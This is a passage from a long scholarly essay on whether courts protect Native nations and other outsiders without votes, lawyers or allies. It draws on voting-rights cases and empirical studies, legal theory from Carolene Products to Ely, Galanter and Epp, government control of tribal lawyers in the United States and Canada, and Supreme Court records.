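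Udall's opinion poses another problem for the claim. To show that Indians were not really under guardianship, he listed earlier cases in which his court had upheld their rights. It had accepted a reservation Indian as a juror and let another obtain a trucker's certificate. It had also ordered the state game warden to give a third man a hunting and fishing license, although state law forbade Indians to hunt or fish off their own reservations. So Arizona's judges had protected people who could not vote, once against the legislature. But the state gave up little in these rulings, and the court was less generous in 1928, when the question was who would choose Arizona's government.

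Even after Native people in Arizona won the right to vote in court, literacy tests remained a barrier until Congress banned them nationwide in 1970, according to the Inter Tribal Council of Arizona (ITCA 2026). In New Mexico, Joseph Montoya lost the 1960 race for lieutenant governor by 287 votes, a margin small enough that Navajo votes may well have decided it. According to the Department of the Interior, he then challenged the right of Navajos on the reservation to vote. The secretary of the interior, Stewart Udall, filed a brief on the Navajos' side that relied heavily on the opinion in *Harrison*, which his father had written. Justice Carmody, writing for New Mexico's supreme court in 1962, held that the Navajos could vote. Politicians have a reason to court a bloc that can decide elections, but some of them also have a reason to keep it from voting.

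### Two studies of the Voting Rights Act

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 is a good test of whether votes themselves improve a group's treatment, because Congress imposed it on southern states whose governments did not want it. Before the act, fewer than eight percent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. By 1967, more than half of Black adults were registered in every southern state.

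The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the literacy tests that seven southern states had used, chiefly to keep Black citizens from registering. Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas had no such test but had similar histories of slavery and disenfranchisement. Using data from 1957 to 1982, the economists Cascio and Washington examined whether state funds shifted toward counties with more Black residents after 1965, and whether they shifted further in the seven states than in the other four. Counties in the two groups of states had followed similar trends before the act, which makes it more likely that the act caused any later difference.

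In a typical county of a state that had lost its literacy test, state transfers per resident rose 12.4 percent more than in a comparison county with the same share of Black residents. Transfers rose by another five percent for each additional ten percentage points in the Black share of a county's population. Turnout and transfers rose roughly in proportion. Most of the money was for education. White politicians seem to have changed how they spent money because they had new voters to please. Black officeholders do not explain the result, because their numbers grew substantially only about two decades after the act.

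The study cannot show who benefited within a county, and the economists acknowledge that some of the money may not have reached Black schools or neighborhoods. Related research suggests that Black residents did gain. According to Equitable Growth's *How combating voter suppression can help close the economic divides*, Abhay Aneja and Carlos Avenancio-León found that the gap between Black and white wages narrowed more in counties where the act gave stronger protection, mainly because Black workers got more public jobs. These findings concern school funding and employment rather than legal rights.

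*The Franchise, Policing, and Race* (Facchini, Knight and Testa, 2025) examines treatment under the law more directly, comparing southern counties placed under the act's special federal oversight with similar counties that were not. Relative to the comparison counties, Black arrest rates fell in covered counties with more newly enfranchised Black residents, while white arrest rates showed no such pattern. The fall came from arrests by sheriffs, who are always elected, and from arrests for less serious offenses. Federal inquiries had found that southern police often arrested Black people for minor crimes without any basis, so the fall probably means that officers were abusing their power less.

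Some cities elect their police chief and others appoint one, which allows a further check. In an earlier version of the paper, Facchini, Knight and Testa (2020) found a similar fall under elected chiefs but no change for city police as a whole. They also tested whether changes in crime or in the suppression of civil rights protests could explain the results, and concluded that neither could.

These findings are strong evidence for one premise of the membership claim, that officials treat people better when those people can punish them. They don't show that votes lead courts to uphold a group's rights. A sheriff can stop making baseless arrests without a lawsuit, and he gives up little by doing so. Federal judges aren't elected, so voters could influence them only indirectly, through the politicians who appoint them. Both studies also concern a population that made up a large share of many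 counties, and neither concerns a dispute over land or a treaty.

There may be no comparable study of Native voters. Brennan Center (2024) attributes the shortage of quantitative research on the barriers they face to inadequate data. The Voting Rights Act did little for them until 1975, when Congress required ballots and help in other languages, including Indigenous ones, wherever enough voters had limited English. That threshold might make a good study possible, since a researcher could compare counties just above and just below it. But on many reservations tribal or federal officers make most of the arrests, so the county sheriff may be the wrong official to study.

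### Courts as a substitute for votes

If votes mainly influence officials who face elections, people without votes might still turn to judges. Jackson Giles, a Black man who had voted in Montgomery, Alabama, for about thirty years, tried this after the state adopted a new constitution in 1901. Its registration rules let local registrars reject anyone they thought lacked good character or did not understand a citizen's duties, and the registrars rejected nearly all Black applicants. Soon only about 3,000 of the roughly 180,000 Black men of voting age were registered. Giles sued on behalf of more than 5,000 others.

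In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes refused to order Alabama's registrars to enroll Giles as a voter. If the system was a fraud, as Giles alleged, adding another name to the list would only make the Court a party to it. And if the white population was determined to keep Black men from voting, Holmes did not think a court order would stop it, since the Court had no practical way to supervise the state's elections. Holmes wrote that relief would have to come from the people of the state or the political branches of the federal government. The Court had given Lone Wolf much the same answer less than four months before. But Alabama's white voters had just taken Giles's vote away, and Congress had repealed most of its laws protecting Black voters in 1894.

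The Court suggested a different approach in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), which upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable oil. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that judges should usually presume economic laws to be valid, but in his fourth footnote he suggested some exceptions. Courts might look harder at laws that interfere with the political process, since voters cannot easily repeal a law that keeps them from voting. They might do the same for laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", because prejudice can shut such groups out of the political bargaining by which minorities normally protect themselves.

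The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely built a general theory on this footnote in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that judges should leave most policy choices to elected legislators but step in when those in power are blocking the channels of political change or when prejudice leads a majority to ignore a minority's interests. Judges are well placed to do this because they don't need anyone's vote. Under Ely's approach, courts would give the most protection to the people with the least electoral power, which is nearly the opposite of what the membership claim predicts.

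Ely also used the idea of virtual representation to explain why outsiders sometimes do well without votes. When a law has to treat outsiders and insiders alike, the insiders' votes protect both. This would explain why the Russian company with the shipbuilding contracts won compensation and the Tee-Hit-Ton did not. American businesses had a stake in the rule that protected the company, but no white voter had a stake in protecting aboriginal title.

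In *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985), Bruce Ackerman argued that Stone had picked the wrong minorities, because being discrete and insular is often an advantage in politics. People who live near one another and share churches, clubs and newspapers can organize easily and put pressure on members who leave the work to others. He thought the groups that most need help from courts are those whose members are scattered or can hide who they are, such as the poor and, at the time, gay people.

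Ackerman's argument fits Native nations well in one respect, because a reservation is about as discrete and insular as a community can be and already has a government that can speak for its members. But the argument holds only if the group can vote and others are willing to bargain with it. Arizona and Utah used the separateness of reservation Indians as a reason to deny them the vote. Organizing well also doesn't make a group larger. In 1948 Native people were 11.5 percent of Arizona's population, enough to affect many elections there, but a tiny share of the electorate that chose Congress.

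The political scientist Robert Dahl had already examined a version of the question of whether judges behave as Ely hoped in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957). Dahl looked at all 78 cases in which the Supreme Court had struck down a federal law. When the Court had blocked a major policy soon after Congress adopted it, Congress usually got its way eventually, though sometimes only after twenty years or more. He attributed this mainly to appointments, because a seat on the Court had opened about every 22 months and most presidents could soon change its balance. Dahl concluded that the justices' views are never out of line for long with those of the country's lawmaking majority. He also found that when the Court did defy Congress, it had often helped slaveholders or employers against much weaker people.

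Dahl's finding is a serious problem for Ely's theory as a prediction of what courts do, but Dahl counted only laws passed by Congress. Courts may still protect a minority against a state or county when national leaders agree or don't much mind. That describes the Native voting cases of 1948 quite well. Arizona and New Mexico were among the last states to bar Native people from voting, and the Truman administration wanted those bans gone. Giles had no such support in Washington in 1903.

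The Court has also not extended Stone's idea to most federal laws about tribes, where a theory like Ely's could have helped them most. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), it held that a hiring preference for members of recognized tribes was based on political status, not race, and so did not need the close scrutiny that racial classifications receive. That helped the tribes in that case, because strict review might have ended the preference. But it also means that harmful laws based on tribal status get the same light review.

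### Native voting rights in 2026

Native plaintiffs have usually succeeded in voting cases. A 2008 review that NARF cites found 74 such cases, of which the plaintiffs won or favorably settled 68 and lost four. Lawyers tend to choose cases they expect to win, so this record probably overstates how willing courts are to help. It is still far better than *Lone Wolf* or *Tee-Hit-Ton* would lead one to expect. One likely reason is that a judge can uphold a right to vote without ordering anyone to give back land.

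Court victories over voting restrictions do not always last. In 2020 a court struck down Montana's limits on collecting other people's ballots, a common practice in isolated Native communities where mail service is poor. The legislature restricted it again within months, and the tribes had to go back to court, where they won again. Distance and poor mail service also reduce turnout, even without new laws. According to the Brennan Center, average turnout on tribal lands was 11 percentage points lower than elsewhere from 2012 to 2022. If people on the lands it studied had voted at the same rate as others in their states in 2020, they would have cast about 160,000 more votes.

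The most important recent dispute is over how much Native votes count once cast. A legislature can weaken a group by splitting it among several districts, as in the example of the 3,000 voters, or by packing it into one district where many of its votes are surplus. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act has been the main legal tool against both methods. According to Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang*, Congress amended it in 1982 to cover maps that give minority voters less opportunity to elect the candidates they prefer, even when nobody can prove the legislature intended this.

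The Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa and the Spirit Lake Tribe used Section 2 to challenge the legislative map that North Dakota adopted in 2021. They won in November 2023 after a four-day trial. The judge found that Native Americans held no state senate seats and two house seats under the state's map, according to the Native American Rights Fund's *Tribes Forced to Re-argue their Successful Challenge of Discriminatory Map* (2026). Either of the tribes' proposed maps would have given them one senate seat and three house seats.

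North Dakota appealed, and the federal appeals court for seven midwestern and southern states ruled that only the attorney general of the United States, and no private party, could sue under Section 2. This would have ended most enforcement in those states. CBS News' *Supreme Court tells lower courts to take new look* cites a count by the law professor Ellen Katz, who found private plaintiffs in 96.4 percent of the Section 2 claims that had led to published decisions since 1982. The Supreme Court put the ruling on hold, which temporarily kept the tribes' preferred map in place, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court sends closely watched Native American voting rights decision back* (2026).

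On April 29, 2026, while the North Dakota case was still pending, the justices changed the law it depended on. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), six of them held that Louisiana had violated the Constitution by drawing a second majority-Black congressional district to comply with Section 2. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the section applies only where the evidence strongly suggests that a state drew its districts to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers must now offer an alternative map, drawn without race in mind, that meets all of the state's legitimate goals, including political ones such as protecting incumbents. They must also show that racial differences in voting are not simply differences in party.

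Alito argued that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, so Congress cannot use it to ban maps for their effects alone. He also noted that the South had changed greatly, and that race and party now overlap so much that losing parties could present political complaints as racial ones. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that proving a racial motive is nearly impossible. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) summarizes her view that, unless there is damning evidence against it, a state now need only say that its map is a partisan gerrymander, which federal courts do not police.

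*Callais* is roughly what Dahl would have predicted. Under President Joe Biden, the Justice Department had asked the Court to set aside the ruling against Louisiana's map. Under President Trump, it asked the Court to uphold that ruling, and the Court did. The justices broke from this pattern two months later when they rejected Trump's order on birthright citizenship, but that was a presidential order, not an act of Congress. Either way, *Callais* shows that a statute won partly through votes can lose much of its force without Congress amending it.

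On May 18 the Court set aside the appeals court's ruling against the tribes and sent their case back for reconsideration in light of *Callais* (Benallie, 2026, *North Dakota tribes will re-argue their voter discrimination case*). This removed the ruling against private suits but did not settle whether such suits are allowed. In June the Court left in place a related decision for the same seven states. According to Wang (2026, *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool*), that decision strikes down a key means of enforcing the Voting Rights Act's protections for voters who have a disability or cannot read or write.

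On August 28, the tribes asked the trial court for permission to file a new complaint alleging that North Dakota intended to discriminate and sorted voters by race without a good enough reason. Law360's *Tribes Urge ND Court To Keep Voting Map Claims Alive* reports that they have since urged the court to reject the state's attempt to dismiss their claims. They now have to separate race from party, which will be hard if Native voters in North Dakota mostly favor one party. But they may have an advantage that Black voters in Louisiana lacked, because the two tribes' reservations have legal boundaries and, they argue, North Dakota's own districting rules support putting the reservations together. If the court agrees, their status as separate polities will have helped make their votes as citizens count.

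## Lawyers and organizations: the means to bring a case

The two tribes in the North Dakota case have been in court over the state's map since 2022, and have needed lawyers, people who can draw alternative maps, and experts on how different groups vote. Courts act only on cases brought to them, so someone has to notice the injury, file before the deadline, collect evidence, answer the other side's experts, pay for an appeal, and return to court if officials ignore the order. A people that can't do these things gets little from a right, even if the treaty or statute behind it is clear.

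Among the positions a weaker people can hold inside a polity, having lawyers depends least on holding the others. The Cherokee had excellent lawyers in 1831 without being citizens or voters, and Chinese immigrants, whom federal law barred from naturalizing, hired lawyers for many suits later in the century. These cases can be used to study what lawyers achieve for clients without citizenship or the vote.

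### Why frequent litigants tend to win

The law scholar Marc Galanter gave the classic answer in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* describes as perhaps the most influential article in its field. In *Afterword*, Galanter recommends starting with the parties to a lawsuit rather than with rules or institutions. He distinguishes "one-shotters," who rarely go to court, such as a tenant facing eviction, from "repeat players," who bring or defend similar cases all the time, such as an insurance company or a tax office.

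A repeat player has seen the problem before and can write its contracts and keep its records with the next lawsuit in mind. It employs specialists, knows the court's staff, and can absorb an occasional loss. It can also litigate to shape the rule rather than to win the case. Suppose an insurer faces 1,000 claims of $2,000 each, all governed by the same unclear rule. A $50,000 appeal makes no sense for a claimant with $2,000 at stake, but it does for the insurer, because a favorable precedent could be worth up to $2 million. The insurer can pay the strongest claims in full to keep them out of higher courts, and appeal only when the facts are on its side. After some years the precedents will tend to favor the insurer, even if every judge was fair.

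Galanter's argument leads to the same conclusion as the membership claim, but for a different reason. The argument for the membership claim relied on the assumption that officials protect people who can punish them. If Galanter is right, weak parties may lose consistently even before judges who have no wish to please anyone.

For most of American history, an Indian tribe was close to a pure one-shotter. It had only one treaty or a few, so it could not give up a weak case and wait for a better one. Its usual opponents, the federal government and the states, were in court constantly. The obvious remedy is for one-shotters to act together, and Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* presents the chance of reform through coordinated action as a central question of the essay.

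### Epp's comparison of four countries

Epp (1998), in *The Rights Revolution*, tested a related idea on the history of individual rights. In the mid-1930s fewer than 10 percent of the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions concerned individual rights other than property rights, and by the late 1960s almost 70 percent did. Epp thought the usual explanations (the Bill of Rights, liberal judges and a popular belief in rights) all mattered but left out the cost of bringing cases. A constitutional lawsuit usually costs more than the plaintiff can win, and one victory changes the law only slightly. Sustained litigation therefore needs what he calls a support structure of rights-advocacy organizations, willing and able lawyers, and sources of money.

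He compared the United States, Canada, Britain and India from 1960 to 1990, recording at five-year intervals how much of each high court's work concerned rights. He looked most closely at women's rights and the rights of criminal defendants. The United States had had a bill of rights since 1791 and India since 1950, while Canada adopted its charter only in 1982 and Britain had nothing comparable. Judges sympathetic to rights had led all four high courts at some point. Judicial protection of rights grew most in the United States and Canada, modestly in Britain, and least in India.

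India is the most informative of the four countries. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, leading Indian judges greatly expanded the constitution's protection for equality and for the poor, so the country had both a bill of rights and judges willing to extend it. But Indian lawyers mostly practiced alone and few organizations financed cases, and Epp found no steady litigation that built on what the judges had done. Such litigation still grew somewhat in Britain, which had a conservative judiciary and no bill of rights.

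His American evidence depends on timing. Civil liberties cases first reached the Supreme Court in large numbers soon after activists formed lasting organizations, chiefly the American Civil Liberties Union in 1920, and well before liberals gained control of the Court in 1937. Women's-rights cases multiplied after 1971, a few years after money and lawyers for them began to appear, while new appointments were moving the Court to the right. Three justices who had rejected a woman's claim in 1961 accepted a broader one in 1971, which suggests that the cases had changed more than the judges had.

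Four countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and people may found and fund legal organizations because they sense that judges are receptive. Epp accepts that judges' decisions encourage people to do this, but he finds that the organizations usually came first. He also left property rights out of his definition, which is a bigger problem for the present question. His litigants mostly wanted officials to stop mistreating them, whereas tribes have often wanted land, water or the power to govern, and granting those takes more from the other side.

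### Washington's approval of tribal lawyers

A government that expects to be sued has an interest in who can hire a lawyer. On March 3, 1871, in the same appropriations act that ended treaty-making, Congress barred anyone from making an agreement with a tribe for paid services concerning its lands, or its claims under treaties with the United States, without written approval from both the commissioner of Indian affairs and the secretary of the interior. Fitzpatrick, in *Federal Gatekeeping and Hollow Sovereignty*, counts at least eleven occasions on which Congress legislated about tribal lawyers over the next 130 years.

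Congress was trying to stop real fraud. A House committee reported in 1873 that lawyers were charging tribes large fees for work of little or no value. A tribe with an unpaid annuity was a tempting client because the sum at stake was large and many of its members could not read the contract. In 1872 Congress added a requirement that the parties sign before a judge. Another section of that year's act, which remains in the U.S. Code's *Contracts and agreements with Indian tribes*, required the lawyer to submit a sworn list of everything he had done and had the secretary and the commissioner decide how much of his fee he had earned.

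But many of the claims were against the United States, and often concerned the Interior Department's own handling of tribal land and money. In those cases an officer of the defendant could reject the plaintiff's lawyer, limit his fee and evaluate his work. A lawyer who hoped for more tribal clients had a reason not to annoy the department. The secretary could also delay a decision on a contract, which had the same effect as refusing it for as long as the delay lasted.

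Later reforms kept the arrangement. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, meant to strengthen tribal governments, let tribes that organized under it hire lawyers, but the secretary had to approve the choice of lawyer and the fee. In 1946 Congress created a commission to hear old tribal claims against the United States and capped lawyers' fees at 10 percent of any recovery unless an approved contract set a different fee. Large awards led to new stories of greedy lawyers, and in 1953 a Senate subcommittee recommended keeping the approval rule. By then Commissioner Dillon Myer had refused to approve the lawyer the Pyramid Lake Paiute of Nevada wanted. Felix Cohen, who had represented Miguel Trujillo in the New Mexico voting case, accused Myer's bureau of denying tribes the lawyers of their choice.

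Under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, a contract counted as approved if the department neither granted nor denied the application within ninety days. Officials could still refuse, and delays continued. Fitzpatrick cites a tribe that waited a year for an answer in the 1990s. Congress exempted some self-governing tribes in 1994 and dropped the general approval requirement in March 2000. Some tribal constitutions may still require approval. A 1952 statute also requires it for five tribes, including the Cherokee, except for lawyers who pursue claims against the United States.

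This requirement may have obstructed tribes as well as protected them. Tribes needed some check on dishonest lawyers, but it did not have to come from the other side in the lawsuit. For 86 years the law also required a judge's involvement. When Congress simplified the procedure in 1958, it removed the judge as a needless burden but kept the secretary, which is hard to explain if fraud was the only worry.

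### Canada's section 141

Canada went further in 1927. Under section 141 of the Indian Act, anyone who asked for or received money from an Indian to pursue a claim for a tribe or band needed the written consent of the superintendent general of Indian affairs. The penalty was a fine of $50 to $200 or up to two months in prison, according to the text reproduced in Mathias and Yabsley's *Conspiracy of Legislation*. Because lawyers expect payment, the section prevented most bands from hiring one to press a claim unless the government agreed, even though it did not mention lawyers.

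The section followed a series of campaigns in which Indigenous groups had hired lawyers, including Deskaheh's complaint to the League of Nations. In 1926 the Allied Indian Tribes of British Columbia asked Parliament to let them take a claim to nearly the whole province to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal. A parliamentary committee dismissed the claim the next spring and complained of agitation. According to The Conversation, the minister, Charles Stewart, told Parliament that the new section would protect Indians from lawyers who charged high fees for hopeless cases. The article argues that a law aimed at exploitative outsiders would not have applied to Indians who raised money among themselves. The timing is stronger evidence against Stewart's explanation, because Parliament acted just as a well-organized claim was getting close to a court outside the government's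 control.

Historians long knew little about how officials used section 141, and many assumed they rarely used it. In 2026 *An Unwarranted Restraint*, by Swiffen, Cherry and colleagues, reported findings from the department's files. Soon after the section took effect, a Toronto lawyer named Royce McCuaig wrote on behalf of Indigenous clients to ask what it covered. Duncan Campbell Scott, who still ran the department, consulted the deputy minister of justice, Stuart Edwards. Edwards decided that "prosecution" of a claim included every preparatory step, such as raising money and gathering evidence, although a member of his staff had noted that the word normally meant starting a case in court. He also said that applicants should disclose the legal basis of their claim and their supporting documents to the government in advance. The superintendent general could then refuse permission for any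 reason or none, with no appeal.

The researchers have so far found only two cases in which officials laid charges, and one conviction. Officials seem to have doubted that a judge would uphold the section. In 1935 the department's secretary warned that a court might think it "puts an unwarranted restraint upon the Indians". Officials instead used the section to justify watching, questioning and intimidating leaders who tried to unite several nations behind a land claim. In 1943 the department investigated Jules Sioui, a Wendat leader, for collecting travel money. It concluded that he had not broken the law, but still tried to discredit him.

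A low number of prosecutions could mean that the law frightened people into giving up or that everyone ignored it. McCuaig's letters suggest fear, since he asked for guidance before doing anything. A count of the claims that bands abandoned would settle the matter, but nobody has one. Parliament repealed the section in 1951. The Nisga'a, whose land committee had been among the campaigners of the 1920s, did not get a ruling on their title from Canada's Supreme Court until the *Calder* case of 1973.

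Both governments said they were protecting Indians, and in the United States this was partly true. But neither would have had much reason to supervise tribal lawyers so closely if it had thought their lawsuits harmless. This supervision is some of the best evidence that lawyers matter, because it came from those who expected to pay if the lawyers won.

### From one-shotters to a repeat player

In November 1944, about eighty delegates from some fifty tribes met in Denver and founded the National Congress of American Indians (NCAI). It relied on dues and donations and was often short of both. It filed a brief in the Arizona voting case of 1948 and later fought termination. But it was mainly a lobby and could not have run lawsuits for hundreds of tribes.

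President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty brought lawyers in larger numbers. From the mid-1960s the federal government paid for legal aid offices in poor communities, including reservations. Because these lawyers charged their clients nothing, they could take cases that made no financial sense for the individual. Rosalind McClanahan, a Navajo who worked on the reservation, objected when Arizona took $16.20 in state income tax from her wages. Lawyers from the reservation's legal aid office carried her case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which held in 1973 that the state could not tax Navajos on income they earned on the reservation. Her lawyers were litigating to establish a rule rather than to recover the money, which Galanter thought only repeat players were able to do.

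The Native American Rights Fund (NARF), a nonprofit law firm, grew out of one of these legal aid programs in 1970 with a grant from the Ford Foundation. It concentrated on cases that would set precedents for many tribes. Its lawyers helped tribes in Washington State establish a treaty right to half of the harvestable salmon, and helped the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot bring a land claim in Maine. Federal agencies and the Ford Foundation therefore paid for much of the early work. The tribes had lawyers because they had allies, and Congress or the foundation could have withdrawn the money, so it is hard to credit lawyers alone with the victories of the 1970s.

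In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not apply its gambling rules to bingo and card games on reservations, and casinos later gave some tribes money for lawyers. But the Court's attitude to tribes was changing. In 2001 tribes suffered two bad defeats there, one over a tribe's power to tax a hotel's guests and the other over a tribal court's power to hear a suit against state game wardens. Tribal leaders then met in Washington to discuss what to do, starting on the morning of September 11. According to the Tribal Supreme Court Project's *25th Anniversary Report* (2026), many of those who stayed after the attacks continued the meeting and heard the lawyer Riyaz Kanji propose that tribes copy the states, which had set up a joint center for Supreme Court advocacy in the 1990s and done better afterwards.

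NARF and NCAI have run the resulting Tribal Supreme Court Project ever since. It is close to a textbook attempt to turn hundreds of one-shotters into one repeat player. Staff have followed 550 cases, found specialists to argue them, held practice hearings, and coordinated the briefs that outside supporters file. More than 300 lawyers and scholars volunteer. Tribes also contribute money, and Native News Online's *Supreme Court Sovereignty Project Gets $600K Boost* describes one such gift.

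In its early years the Project mainly tried to keep cases away from the Supreme Court, even when a tribe had lost in a lower court. A defeat in one federal circuit binds only the courts of that region, while a Supreme Court precedent applies to every tribe in the country. In *Indians Try to Keep Cases Away From High Court* (2010), a lawyer named Guest complains that the Court seemed to look beyond the case before it and extend its rulings to future ones. The policy was sensible, but hard on the tribe that had to accept its loss. It also depended on the cooperation of tribes the Project did not control.

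### The record at the Supreme Court

If organized counsel were enough to win cases, tribes should have won more often as they gained more of it. Turtle Talk's *Supreme Court Outcomes* counts the results for the earlier decades, and the Native American Rights Fund's *Tribal Supreme Court Project Ten Year Report* (2011) counts them for the Project's first decade. The periods in the table overlap slightly, and a "term" begins in October of the year given.

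| Period | Results for tribal interests | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 1987 | 49 wins in 82 cases | Turtle Talk |
| 1987 to 2005 | 12 wins in 48 cases, counting ties as losses | Turtle Talk |
| 2001 to 2004 terms | 4 wins, 3 losses, 2 draws | Native American Rights Fund |
| 2005 to 2010 terms | no wins, 7 losses | Native American Rights Fund |
| 2015 to 2024 terms | 14 wins, 6 losses | Tribal Supreme Court Project |

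Tribes' share of wins fell from about 60 percent to 25 percent after 1987, although by then they had more lawyers, experience and money than ever before. The Project's first decade is close to a controlled comparison, because its staff did the same work throughout. Results got much worse after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005 and Samuel Alito replaced Sandra Day O'Connor a few months later. The numbers are small, and two of the four early wins came from a single decision in paired cases. Still, most of the later losses were by wide margins, so better briefs would probably not have reversed them. The poor results continued after 2010, and Berger (2017), in *Hope for Indian Tribes in the U.S. Supreme Court?*, puts the loss rate for the first decade under Roberts at 82 percent.

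Part of the decline may reflect which cases the Court chose to hear. The justices turn down most petitions and often take a case because they suspect the court below was wrong. They decided 16 Indian law cases in the Project's first decade and reversed 13 at least in part. Tribes had won all seven of the cases from 2005 to 2010 in the lower courts. The Native American Rights Fund found that tribes had won in the courts below in about half of the 259 disputes in which someone asked for review during that decade. American judges were therefore generally much less hostile to tribes than the Supreme Court's record suggests. The table also does not count it as a win when a tribe persuades the justices not to take a case.

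The recent figure of 14 wins to 6 losses slightly overstates tribes' success because it includes a four-to-four tie, which left a tribe's lower-court victory in place, and a case the Court decided in 2014, before the period began. Without them, the record is 12 to 6. Two of the 12 wins supported the authority of tribal courts but went against Native defendants in federal prosecutions. The improvement is still large. The Tribal Supreme Court Project claims some credit for it but concedes that the Court's membership may also explain it.

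Two Oklahoma cases suggest that it matters a great deal who sits on the Supreme Court. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court held by five to four that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation still existed, which limited the state's power to prosecute crimes there. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Ruth Bader Ginsburg were in the majority. Ginsburg died two months later, and Amy Coney Barrett took her seat. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Court held, again by five to four, that Oklahoma could prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Barrett was in the majority and Gorsuch dissented. The legal questions were different, but the other eight justices split the same way in both cases. Tribal lawyers can help the justices understand a case, but presidents and senators choose the justices, and tribes can influence that choice mainly through politics.

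### Do court victories change anything?

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg doubts that courts can produce much social change even when the right side wins. *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts?* (Dixon 2024) reviews the third edition of his 1991 book, *The Hollow Hope*. Rosenberg argues that existing law limits the rights judges can recognize, other branches of government limit courts' independence, and courts lack the tools to design policies and carry them out. He thinks a ruling can still take effect if others reward compliance or punish defiance, if a market can deliver what the court ordered, or if officials who already want to act can use the ruling as cover.

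School segregation is Rosenberg's best-known example. The Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), yet a decade later only about one in a hundred Black children in the states of the old Confederacy attended school with white children. Congress then threatened to withhold money from segregated schools, and by the early 1970s about nine in ten Black children in those states attended school with white children. If Rosenberg is right, the lawyers who won *Brown* achieved little until they had allies in Congress. *Worcester v. Georgia* fits his view even better, since the Cherokee were still forced off their land after the Court ruled in their favor.

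Rosenberg's critics object mainly to his standard of success. Dixon cites Mark Tushnet, who thinks that Rosenberg allows too little time for change, and Malcolm Feeley, who points out that a reform can matter even when it disappoints its supporters. Kim Lane Scheppele asks how anyone can know what would have happened without the ruling. Congress might have passed its civil rights laws in the same year without *Brown*, but nobody can test this. Others object that Rosenberg looks at courts too much in isolation, because a ruling also changes what legislators do next. Dixon adds that the wording of an order matters, because deadlines and continued supervision can make it harder for officials to do nothing.

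Epp's reply bears more directly on lawyers. He accepts that courts have weak powers of enforcement, so he argues that organizations are needed after a victory as well as before it. Someone has to tell people about the new right, bring the next case when officials evade it, and use the threat of a lawsuit in bargaining. Desegregation moved faster in states bordering the North, where many officials favored it and used *Brown* to push it through. Union negotiators have likewise used court decisions on equal pay to win better contracts. Rosenberg could accept most of this, since the border-state officials are a good example of people who wanted a court ruling to justify what they already favored.

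The Maine land claim is harder for him to explain. When the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot began it, they were a tiny share of the state's population and had few powerful allies there. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled that a 1790 act requiring federal consent for purchases of Indian land protected them. The ruling returned no land, but it left the ownership of more than half of Maine in doubt, and some towns had trouble borrowing money. State leaders who had not taken the tribes seriously now needed an agreement. In 1980 Congress provided $81.5 million to settle the claim. So a lawsuit can sometimes create the political support it needs by making delay harmful to people with influence. But the tribes had claimed about 12 million acres, and the settlement gave them money to buy only around 300,000.

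## Outsiders whom courts protected, and the allies who helped them

The Passamaquoddy and Penobscot were American citizens when they brought their claim in Maine. People who were not citizens have also won in American courts, sometimes against governments that were determined to win. Their victories are the strongest evidence against the membership claim, because they suggest that American law protects people as persons, whether or not they belong to the polity.

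### Bickel's persons and Arendt's stateless

The constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel (1973) defended this view of American law in *Citizenship in the American Constitution*. He pointed out that the original Constitution never defined citizenship and made little depend on it except eligibility for a few offices. A president or senator had to be a citizen, but a judge did not. The Bill of Rights uses the words "people" and "person". On his account, citizenship became important through the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, in which Chief Justice Roger Taney took "people of the United States" to mean citizens and held that no descendant of African slaves could be one. After the Civil War, Congress wrote a definition of citizenship into the Fourteenth Amendment to overrule him. In 1873, in a case about New Orleans butchers, the Supreme Court left the amendment's clause on the privileges of citizens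 with almost no effect, so later lawyers had to rely on the neighboring clauses, which protect any "person".

Bickel thought this was lucky, because governments can take away the citizenship they give, and officials find it easier to decide that someone is not a citizen than that he is not a person. So when Chief Justice Earl Warren called citizenship "the right to have rights" in a 1958 dissent, Bickel objected that Warren was unwittingly repeating Taney. John Roberts used Warren's phrase again in the birthright case of 2026.

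The phrase goes back to Hannah Arendt, a Jewish thinker who fled Nazi Germany and lost her German citizenship in 1937. In *Hannah Arendt on Statelessness and the Refugee Problem*, an extract from *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt (1951) described the growing number of people after the First World War whom no state accepted as its own. Human rights were supposed to protect people who had nothing else, but no government would enforce them for the stateless. Their calamity, she wrote, was to lose "a community willing and able to guarantee any rights whatsoever" (reproduced in For Work / Against Work). She thought that even a slave had a place in society that the stateless lacked. Verso Books' *Nothing but human on the right to have rights* adds that the stateless seem to have agreed, since the less they had besides their humanity, the more urgently they demanded a nationality.

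Arendt also proposed testing whether someone has fallen outside the law by asking whether committing a crime would improve his position. The police could lock up or expel a stateless man without a hearing, but if he stole something he would get a lawyer and a trial.

A more recent example supports her. According to *Can a Citizen be Sovereign?*, Britain stripped at least 53 people of their nationality after 2006, and drone strikes later killed some of them without any public reaction in Britain. Drone strikes on American citizens caused much more argument in the United States.

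Bickel and Arendt disagree less than they seem to. Bickel described what a working government had promised everyone in its territory, while Arendt described people whom no government wanted. Bickel also conceded that only a citizen has a right against the whole world to be in the country, and that enemy aliens may face fairly harsh restrictions in wartime. If he is right, outsiders should often win cases about how the government treats them inside the country but often lose cases about entering or staying. If Arendt is right, even their victories about treatment should last only while the polity remains willing to enforce them.

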